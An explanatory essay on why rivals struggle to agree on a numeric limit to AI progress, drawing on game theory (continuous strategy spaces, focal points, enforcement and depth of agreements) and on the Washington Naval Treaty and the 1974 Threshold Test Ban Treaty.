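# Why it is hard to agree on a limit to AI progress: choices of degree in arms control and AI development

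## Cooperation as a yes-or-no choice and as a choice of degree

Two rivals can agree that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) should slow down and still have no agreement, because they haven't settled how much it should slow. The rivals may be states, such as the United States and China, or the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both have many options between racing and stopping, because they decide how much to spend, how many chips to buy and how long to test one system before building the next, and they can raise or lower each of these by any amount. An agreement to hold back therefore has to set a number as its limit, such as 150 kilotons for an underground nuclear test or 10^26 arithmetic operations for training an AI model.

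Most discussion of AI races borrows from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its two best-known games about cooperation give each player just two options. They explain well why rivals may fail to cooperate at all, but they leave out how much to cooperate. Letting players choose the degree of cooperation makes some problems worse but also makes compromise possible.

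### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In it, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by betraying the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Mutual betrayal is the game's only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

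In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to go for the stag if the other is likely to do the same, and otherwise to take the hare. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag.

This difference matters a lot when drafting a treaty. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is worthless unless someone punishes those who break it, whereas in a stag hunt the promise is enough if the other side believes it.

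### Readings of the AI race

Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can stand in for human thought on most tasks that matter to an economy or an army. In Root's opening model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

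*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to build artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human performance at nearly all mental tasks, as a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it risks war, loss of control over the system and an extreme concentration of power at home. A state that is confident its rival will hold back would therefore rather hold back too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff for a state that thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even imperfect verification, the checking of whether others keep to an agreement, could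 be enough.

Abraham and colleagues show that the two camps differ over how much harm accelerating AI development would do to both countries. In their model, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme. Acceleration raises a country's chance of reaching AGI first but creates a risk to both. If it raises that chance from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 10 units more than coming second, the expected gain is 2 units. If the expected harm to each country is less than 2 units, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they face a stag hunt, which is a coordination game.

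The disagreement over which game this is, then, is largely a disagreement about risk. If winning is worth 1, catastrophe −9 and nobody building 0, a state that builds alone with a probability p of catastrophe has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 9p, which falls to zero when p reaches 10%. Above 10%, it would rather nobody built. But governments can estimate p differently, and if one puts it at 5% and another at 20%, they are playing different games. Abraham and colleagues assume a shared estimate and list this assumption among the limits of their model.

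All of this work limits the choice to two options: cooperate or sabotage, build or refrain, baseline or accelerated. The baseline programme has no specified speed, so two governments could both agree to it with different speeds in mind. Katzke and Futerman give the best defence of limiting the options this way. They expect a superintelligence project to look unlike most civilian AI work, mainly because it would need the very largest data centres. If they are right, it would be clear which projects a ban on superintelligence covered. They concede that this would be less clear if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence with much less computing.

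The political scientist James Fearon made a general case against two-option games in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He observed that negotiators can almost always write a treaty in many ways, and that states disagree about which is best. They have to bargain over the terms before they can worry about anyone breaking them, and a game with only one "cooperate" option leaves out that bargaining.

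### The same race with every speed allowed

An invented example shows what the extra options do. Two AI developers each choose a speed, x, and each receives

4x(own) − 2x(rival) − x(own)²

The first term is the benefit of going faster. The second is the harm that the rival's speed does, and the third is the cost of haste, which climbs more and more steeply. Allow only speeds 1 and 2, and the results are these:

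| | Rival at speed 1 | Rival at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own speed 1** | 1 (rival gets 1) | −1 (rival gets 2) |
| **Own speed 2** | 2 (rival gets −1) | 0 (rival gets 0) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better at speed 2 whatever its rival chooses, so both choose it and get nothing, although both could have had 1. They also have only one possible agreement, that both go at speed 1.

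Now allow every speed from zero upwards. Game theorists call such a set of choices a continuous strategy space. The temptation to race is unchanged: a developer cannot alter its rival's speed, so it maximises 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2. Both go at 2 and both get 0, as before. The possible agreements are what has changed. If both accept a ceiling c and go exactly that fast, each gets 2c − c². A ceiling of 1 yields 1 each, 1.5 yields 0.75, and 1.9 still yields 0.19. Every ceiling from 1 up to, but not including, 2 beats racing, and there are infinitely many of them. (Ceilings below 1 also beat racing, except for a complete stop, but both developers would rather raise them to 1.)

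Researchers have long used continuous versions of the prisoner's dilemma for other purposes. *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents* (2019), a study of simulated agents, lets each player choose a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and calculates payoffs as a weighted average of the four standard ones. With the usual values, two players who cooperate fully get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and two who cooperate at 0.5 get 2.25 each. In biology, according to *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), earlier work found that cooperation can evolve in both the yes-or-no and continuous versions of the game when cooperators cluster in space.

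The developers in the example should easily agree on a ceiling, because they are identical and both prefer 1. Suppose instead that the second developer minds its rival's speed only half as much, so that the middle term of its payoff is −x(rival). It then gets 2 from either racing or a ceiling of 1, so it has no reason to agree to that ceiling. It prefers a ceiling of 1.5, which gives it 2.25. The first developer still prefers 1 and gets only 0.75 at 1.5. Both do better than racing under any ceiling strictly between 1 and 2, but raising the ceiling from 1 towards 1.5 helps the second developer at the first's expense. This is Fearon's bargaining problem, and real rivals would face it without knowing each other's payoffs.

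Fearon also found that when states care more about the future, a deal becomes easier to enforce but can become harder to reach. In Fearon's model, two states each hold out for the one of two deals that favors them, and delay hurts both. The more they care about the future, the more the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. But better terms are also worth more if they will last, and a state loses little by giving way tomorrow instead of today. As concern for the future grows, the expected delay grows without bound. States settle sooner when the deal will matter only for a short time. If that carries over to AI, rivals should find it easier to agree on a ceiling for one year than on one for decades.

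### Focal points

Negotiators do settle on numbers. The standard explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) that they look for an outcome that stands out to everyone, called a focal point.

In most negotiations, there is a range of outcomes that each side would accept rather than lose the deal, and each side knows this about the other. So for any outcome in that range, one party could push for a bit more and expect the other to give way. Bargaining ends only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A point that differs from its neighbours only by degree cannot end the bargaining, because nobody can explain why the retreat should stop there. An arbitrary but conspicuous point can be defended by asking "If not here, where?" Schelling writes that a negotiator who drops from 60%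 to 50% can hold firm there, while one who drops to 49% will seem likely to keep retreating.

Schelling tested the idea on acquaintances, a sample he called unscientific, using puzzles in which partners could not communicate. In one, 40 people had to divide $100 with a partner, and 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, people had to place troops on a map so that two armies would not collide. About three in five drew their line along the river, and those who ignored the river almost never matched one another. Schelling thought the pull of such answers was weaker, but still present, when people can talk. He noted that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares or a round percentage.

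Poison gas is Schelling's best-known case. In the Second World War, the warring countries largely kept to a tacit rule of "no gas". They could have settled on gas against soldiers only, or gas only in defence, and some of those rules might have been fairer. But allowing some gas would have meant agreeing on how much, where and when, which "no gas" made unnecessary.

A conspicuous point is not necessarily a good one. In the worked example, a complete stop is the most conspicuous ceiling, but it gives each of the identical developers 0, the same as racing. Half of racing speed is also easy to notice, and it is ideal for the identical pair but useless to the developer that minds its rival less. What stands out also depends on which figures people see. When Schelling's respondents had to share a tax bill of $25 and knew that their incomes were $100 and $150, most split it 10 to 15. When Schelling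 added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most went back to an equal split. Similarly, AI negotiators who saw a table of training compute (the number of operations that each developer uses to train a model) would probably choose a round number of operations, while negotiators who saw budgets would probably choose a percentage.

### Small breaches and permanent punishment

A ceiling also has to survive cheating, and a choice of degree allows small breaches, which do less harm than large ones but are harder to deter. Suppose the identical developers agree on a ceiling of 1 and one of them goes at 1.1. Its payoff rises from 1 to 1.19, and its rival's falls from 1 to 0.8. The rival can end the deal, but then both will race and it will get 0, so it has a reason to tolerate the breach. It has a reason to tolerate larger ones too, since its payoff does not fall to 0 until the cheat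 reaches a speed of 1.5. In the two-speed game, the only possible breach is a jump to 2, which leaves the rival with −1, so the rival does better to start racing at once.

The rival could instead move to 1.1 too. Both would then get 0.99, so the cheat would lose its advantage and the deal would survive almost intact. But the working ceiling would now be 1.1, and nothing would stop it from rising again, perhaps to 1.2.

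Suppose instead that any breach, however small, ends the deal for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A cheat then has no reason to cheat by a little. It goes straight to 2, collects 4 − 2c for one round, and gets 0 in every round after that. A developer that keeps its word gets 2c − c² in every round. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the deal pays when

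(2c − c²) / (1 − w) ≥ 4 − 2c

which simplifies to w ≥ 1 − c/2. A ceiling of 1 needs a weight of at least 0.5. Players with a weight of 0.4 cannot sustain it, and if 1 and 2 were the only speeds they would be stuck with racing. With every speed available they can sustain a ceiling of 1.2 and get 0.96 each, nearly all of what the stricter deal would have given them.

| Shared ceiling | Payoff to each side per round | Lowest weight on the next round that sustains it |
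|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

The strongest argument for treating restraint as a matter of degree is that impatient or mistrustful rivals who could never keep to a strict limit may still keep to a loose one.

The weight a country gives the next round depends on both its patience and the chance that the round will happen. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end the game, so a country tempted to cheat must consider whether there will be a next round in which it could be punished. A developer that would give the next round a weight of 0.8 if it were sure to happen, but sees an even chance of AGI arriving first, has an effective weight of 0.4. The ceiling therefore has to be looser when AGI seems closer.

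Two rivals are unlikely to carry out a grim trigger threat and abandon a deal for ever over a breach of a tenth of a unit, because both would gain by restoring it. This is so even though the threat is consistent in theory, where racing is each side's best reply once it expects the other to race. A developer that expects the deal to be restored will be tempted to cheat by that tenth.

### Depth

A loose ceiling is easier to keep because it requires a smaller change in behavior. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the depth of an agreement as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the worked example, both developers would have gone at 2 without a ceiling, so a ceiling of 1 has a depth of 1 and a ceiling of 1.2 has a depth of 0.8. The weight needed to sustain a ceiling is half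 its depth.

Some scholars noticed that states mostly comply with treaties, even where nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues reply that high compliance may show only that the treaties are shallow, because states choose which treaties to sign, from what they call an infinitely large set, and avoid those they expect to see broken. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

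In their own model, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty, and both value the next period at 95% of the present one. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%, because as the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits.

The arms control record partly fits this argument. The second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a treaty in 1979 that allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, which Downs and colleagues consider shallow. They admit that later treaties cut much deeper without provisions for enforcement, including the one that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe. They doubt that these treaties contradict their argument, since the Soviet system,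 whose behaviour is the basis for comparison, was collapsing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it shows that depth is hard to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the treaty.

Measuring how much an AI agreement slows development requires estimating how fast developers would have gone without it. If the limit were above anything they had planned, every developer would comply without slowing down.

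### Limit, danger line and alarm level

The worked example may overstate the benefit of loose ceilings because its payoffs change smoothly, so every bit of restraint helps. Harm from AI may not change smoothly. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how defenders of the AI company OpenAI might argue that each half-degree of global warming does further damage, whereas AI does no great harm until it reaches some specific point. If that point lies at a speed of 1.1, a cut from 2 to 1.2 does not improve safety at all.

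According to the blog, a developer probably could not count on noticing such a point soon enough. The blog also reported a reply from people worried about AI, who argued that building harmless systems today brings dangerous ones closer and leaves safety researchers fewer years to prepare. On that view, moving fast does harm well before developers reach the line, so partial restraint is worthwhile even if the line is sharp.

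The limit in an agreement is different from the danger line. Negotiators choose the limit, often because it is a round number, but the danger line is a fact about the world, and they may not know where it is. If they set the limit at 1 and the danger line is at 0.9, harm can occur even when everyone complies. If the danger line is at 1.6, a developer going at 1.1 breaks the agreement without endangering anyone.

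Another choice is the alarm level, the reading at which one party will treat another as in breach. It is usually set above the limit to allow for measurement error. With a limit of 1 and instruments that can be wrong by 0.1, a cautious party might act only on readings above 1.1. Arms control officials have faced the same choice. The preface to Allan Krass's book *Verification*, published in 1985 by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, assumes that total certainty is impossible and asks what scale of evasion would matter militarily. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard bases the alarm level on the danger and tolerates small excesses over the limit. Applying it to AI would require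 a judgment about how large an excess is significant, and therefore about where the danger line is.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more cheating but also accuses more innocent parties. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to weigh these effects. It finds that a system that gives more ambiguous evidence can be better, because it may do more to deter violations and avoid false alarms. American officials had wanted systems that gave clear-cut evidence about Soviet compliance.

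In the worked example, leeway lowers each developer's payoff only slightly. If both creep up from the limit of 1 to the alarm level of 1.1, each gets 0.99 instead of 1. But if a false alarm ends the deal for good, each loses the full 1 in every later round. This comparison no longer holds if the danger line lies between 1 and 1.1, because both developers could then cross it without setting off an alarm.

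## The Washington Naval Treaty: limits on tonnage

In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the weight of their warships. Weight varies continuously, so the five powers had to choose where on the scale to set each limit. They limited the total weight of each navy's battleships and the size of each battleship. They also limited the size of each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, but not the total weight of each navy's cruisers. The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, but the lack of a total limit on cruisers caused trouble almost immediately.

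The three largest navies had been competing to build warships. In 1916 the United States had begun a programme that included 16 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). Japan planned 16 of its own, and Britain announced that it would match or surpass any other fleet. None of the three could easily pay for this. The historian Thomas Buckley, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), reports serious doubts within the American government that Congress would fund even the ships already under construction. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States.

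### How the powers settled on 5:5:3

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 with a full set of proposed figures, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The United States would scrap 15 unfinished capital ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones, about 846,000 tons in total. Britain would give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. No country would start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, replacements could bring the American and British fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

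Hughes based the ratio on existing strength. He argued that each nation was as free to compete as any other and could find grounds for building more, so the only way to end the competition was to stop at once. This reasoning resembles Schelling's later account of focal points.

Other ratios were possible. Buckley estimates that if all three countries had finished their programmes, the ratio of American, British and Japanese tonnage in 1928 would have been 10:11:9. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, believed that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity and that 70% of American strength was the least Japan could accept. "Existing strength" could also be measured in more than one way. Hughes included work already done on unfinished ships, which helped the United States because it had 15 of them.

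The main dispute was over whether Japan should have 60% or 70% of American tonnage. Sadao Asada, in the same volume, traces Japan's demand for 70% to a doctrine of 1907, which held that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than a Japanese fleet at 70%, and 67% stronger than one at 60%. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners also wanted a 50% margin. If both navies were right, the point at which an American attack became likely to succeed lay between the two proposals, which is why ten percentage points mattered so much to them.

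American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept because a codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley had solved Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation. According to the US Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. This knowledge may not have changed the result. *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015) argues that the ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it from strong positions and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's minimum. Asada's account supports this view, reporting that Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, decided as soon as he heard Hughes's offer that Japan had to accept it, and then overruled Kato Kanji.

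In return, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would not add to their fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, and it kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. To balance the *Mutsu*, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans finished two more battleships and the British gained the right to build two. The negotiators then raised the tonnage totals by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 and from 300,000 to 315,000, but kept the ratio the same.

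### What the treaty limited

The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set these limits in tons:

| | Total for Britain and the United States, each | Total for Japan | Total for France and Italy, each | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 | 16-inch |
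| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 (33,000 for up to two) | 8-inch |
| Cruisers and other fighting ships | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10,000 | 8-inch |

The totals for capital ships applied to future replacements. In the meantime, the treaty named the ships each navy could keep. Once the agreed exchanges were complete, Britain would have 558,950 tons, the United States 525,850 and Japan 301,320. Under the replacement schedule, the British and American fleets would not be equal until 1942.

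Negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. Navies measured it differently, and a ship's weight changes as it burns fuel. The treaty created "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This definition applied only to new ships, while existing ships kept their national ratings.

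### Cruisers grow to the limit

Hughes had also proposed totals for smaller ships. Britain and the United States would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000. France was insulted by its low allowance of battleships and accepted it on the condition that there be no totals for the smaller classes, so the treaty kept only the limits on each of those ships. Buckley thinks that Britain, which wanted more cruisers, would probably have blocked the totals if France had not.

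Those limits made 10,000-ton cruisers especially attractive. The treaty counted any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches, as a capital ship unless it was an aircraft carrier. A cruiser of 10,001 tons would therefore have fallen under the ten-year ban on new capital ships, while a navy could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could afford. Navies also had little reason to build smaller cruisers that might have to fight a rival's 10,000-ton ships.

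The treaty's upper limits became the standard for new cruisers. Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes, and the United States followed more slowly. The previous ten American cruisers, planned in 1916, were about 7,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. The next eight, built by the end of the 1920s, belonged to the new 10,000-ton class with 8-inch guns, although the first two came out at about 9,100 tons.

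Buckley notes that American politicians came to resent the British and Japanese cruisers as a breach of the treaty's spirit, even though the treaty plainly allowed them. The politicians had expected the 5:5:3 ratio to apply to entire navies. When France ratified the treaty, it formally declared that the ratio could not be extended to other types of ship.

The navies also shifted effort to other ships and to training. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan tried to make up for the 60% ratio with large, fast submarines, meant to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and with training, which no treaty limited. Asada describes how Kato Kanji, by then commander of the Combined Fleet, ordered relentless night exercises. In August 1927, four cruisers collided during one exercise, causing 120 casualties.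 Kato told his commanders that the navy had to devote itself to such drills even more.

### Failure at Geneva, agreement in London

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller warships, which the Washington treaty had not done. His delegates expected to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers with a few technical adjustments. France and Italy stayed away, and Japan wanted 70% of the British and American tonnage in the smaller ships, but Britain and the United States caused the talks to fail.

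In 1927, Britain and the United States both accepted that their cruiser fleets should be equal, but they disagreed about the level. Britain wanted 50 to 70 cruisers to protect its empire, and the United States would have had to build heavily to match that number. According to Ferris, the Americans insisted on a total that Congress would pay for. In 1921, negotiators had based both the ratio and the level on existing fleets. But the Americans had few modern cruisers in 1927, so freezing fleets at their current size would not have made them equal. The conference collapsed even though British codebreakers had mastered the main American and Japanese codes and could read the other side's messages.

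Coolidge then asked Congress for 15 heavy cruisers, and Congress authorised them in 1929. By the time the powers met again in London in 1930, the Depression had strained every government's budget, and Britain's new prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had accepted a level of cruiser tonnage close to the American one. The negotiators also split cruisers into two classes: heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, and light cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the cruiser limits and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* those for destroyers:

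| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (number) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |

Having two classes of cruiser made it easier to trade. The United States could have more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, without either conceding that the other's navy was superior. Each country's limit still depended on the others'. The Americans had wanted 21 heavy cruisers, but British officials knew that if the United States went above 18, Japan would ask for more than 12, and Britain would then need more than 15.

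The negotiators settled the dispute over Japan's share by delaying some American construction. The United States kept its right to 18 heavy cruisers but agreed not to start the last three until near the end of the treaty. Ferris calculates that this gave Japan almost 70% in practice, though the treaty did not formally grant it 70%. The British official Robert Craigie devised this formula and used decoded messages, which showed how each side reacted, to steer both towards it. Such a deal would have been impossible if the negotiators could choose only between 60% and 70%.

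The London treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. But France and Italy refused limits on their smaller ships, so Britain insisted on a clause that let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits if French or Italian building threatened one of them. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so navies again had a reason to build the largest ship the definition allowed.

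### Declared and actual tonnage

Japan's four *Mogami*-class cruisers, built between 1931 and 1937, were of this new kind. Japan reported them at 8,500 tons each, but Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* puts their actual standard displacement at about 11,000. If those figures are right, each ship was 29% heavier than declared and about 1,000 tons over the limit for a cruiser. Across the class, the undeclared weight totaled about 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers.

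Other powers had little means of checking a ship's tonnage. The Washington treaty required each government to report the displacement, length, beam and draught of every new capital ship and aircraft carrier, but it gave nobody the right to inspect one. Scrapping a battleship is hard to fake, but an extra thousand tons in a cruiser only makes it float a little lower, as a full load of fuel also does. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) finds that American intelligence between the wars judged Japan's industrial and strategic weaknesses accurately but got its naval technology wrong. The Americans were therefore better placed to estimate how much Japan could build than how much a particular ship weighed.

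Buckley dates most of the serious violations to the 1930s. By then the powers were building more new ships, and Japan was losing its commitment to the treaties.

### Japan leaves

Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923. Kato Kanji, who had reportedly wept when Japan accepted 60% and declared that "war with America starts now", gained influence over the navy's planners and fleet officers. In the same year, Japan adopted a national defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable. The London treaty of 1930 openly split the Japanese navy.

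In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, which ended the treaty for all five powers on 31 December 1936. At a last conference in London, Japan demanded parity and the Americans refused any increase in Japan's share. Britain suggested abandoning ratios and limiting only the size and guns of each type of ship. The resulting treaty did roughly that, but Japan did not sign it.

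### Did the treaty work?

The treaty stopped a race in battleships for more than a decade, but it is harder to say how much racing it prevented. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth against what states would have done without it, and historians disagree about what the three navies would have built. Buckley gives a ratio of 10:11:9, assuming that Japan would have completed its programme. Ferris thinks that Japan would have fallen far behind if building had continued, and Kato Tomosaburo's own doubts about the money support this view. The United States might not have finished its ships either, since some were barely begun. But others were more than 80% complete, and it seems unlikely that all three governments would have scrapped so much without a deal.

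The savings are uncertain too. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, and some of the money that would have gone into battleships probably went into carriers and aircraft. Buckley adds that in the late 1930s the United States had to replace the cancelled ships with better ones that cost slightly more.

Goldstein and Maurer partly blame the treaties for Britain and the United States rearming slowly in the 1930s. This charge is weak for the United States, because three presidents chose not to build up to the limits. The treaties set a ratio between the limits, but the actual fleets could depart from it. While Japan built ships and Congress held down spending, the American navy slipped from equality with Britain's to closer to four-fifths of its strength.

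A higher ratio might not have prevented the resentment in Japan. Kato Kanji preferred parity, and the near-70% that Japan obtained in practice in 1930 provoked a worse revolt in its navy than the 60% of 1922. Ferris reckons that Japan did better out of the Washington limits than either rival, since it scrapped far less and kept a share that it might not have been able to afford in an open race. But the officers who hated the treaty were comparing Japan's 3 with its rivals' 5, and the simple ratio that had made agreement possible also made Japan's inferior position obvious to everyone.

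## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: measuring explosions near a limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The limit was harder to check than the scrapping of a battleship, because each side had to infer the other's yields from faint ground waves measured thousands of kilometres away. American officials said their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years.

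### Choosing 150 kilotons

The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that by the early 1970s both countries had largely finished developing their biggest warheads and had less need for very large tests. They also wanted an agreement ready for President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow. The two delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the limit on explosive yield.

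The Soviet weapons ministry and military had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. Timerbaev recalls that the Americans would not discuss figures at that stage. The scale would also have needed strict and complicated monitoring, which the Soviet side did not want, and a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend to other countries. Timerbaev expected the leaders to pick a single figure, such as 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

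Bill Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, described how the final number was chosen at an embassy reception in 1984, and Timerbaev recorded the story in a diary. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this far too high and agreed on 200 with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, but then decided that was still a bit high. At the summit, Nixon proposed 150. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left the room to discuss it with two colleagues and accepted when he returned. When Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room but considers the account fairly reliable.

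The negotiators wanted a single number because it was simple, and they reached 150 kilotons by bargaining down from higher figures. Nothing in this account links that number to a particular level of danger. The limit did exclude tests of a size both countries had been conducting, since Timerbaev counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. But *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the number of tests did not fall after 1974 and that both countries went on developing new warheads.

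The negotiators also had to deal with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used to dig canals and create underground gas storage. The devices were much the same as weapons, so a country could pass off a weapons test as engineering. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same 150-kiloton limit for each peaceful explosion. It took 18 months to negotiate, partly because these explosions happened all over the country, in places where foreign seismologists knew little about the rock.

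### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. To estimate its yield, seismologists first measure the height of the earliest waves to arrive (A) and the time that one wave takes to pass (T). They then calculate

magnitude = log(A/T) + a correction for distance

and average the results from many stations. The logarithm is to base 10, so waves ten times as high add 1 to the magnitude.

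The next step is to convert magnitude into yield, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + a correction for the test site

Seismologists obtain a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. For the Americans, these were mostly their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara.

The correction for the test site caused most of the trouble. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits them well. An explosion there produces a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 higher than an identical one in Nevada, so an analyst who ignores the difference will greatly overestimate Soviet yields.

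The American government kept its values of a and b secret, so this example assumes that b is 0.75. If the true difference between the sites is 0.35 and the analyst makes no correction for it, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. The analyst would then estimate a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons at about 440 kilotons. Even a correction that is too small by 0.1 would put the estimate at about 204 kilotons.

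Seismologists could estimate the difference without visiting Kazakhstan. Waves that travel along the Earth's surface mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so comparing them with waves that pass through it shows how much energy the rock absorbs. Over about a decade, panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the government to use a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests.

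### Charges of Soviet violations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the two main arguments for this claim. The first was that several Soviet tests had produced much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the difference in geology could explain this. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty, as if the Soviet Union had first tested at the limit and then gone above it. But a similar rise had occurred there in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

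Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, they found about as many above the limit. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, averaging 149.7. These figures depend on a site correction of 0.35, and a smaller correction would put more tests above the limit. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect from a country testing up to the limit, and statistical studies at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory reached the same conclusion.

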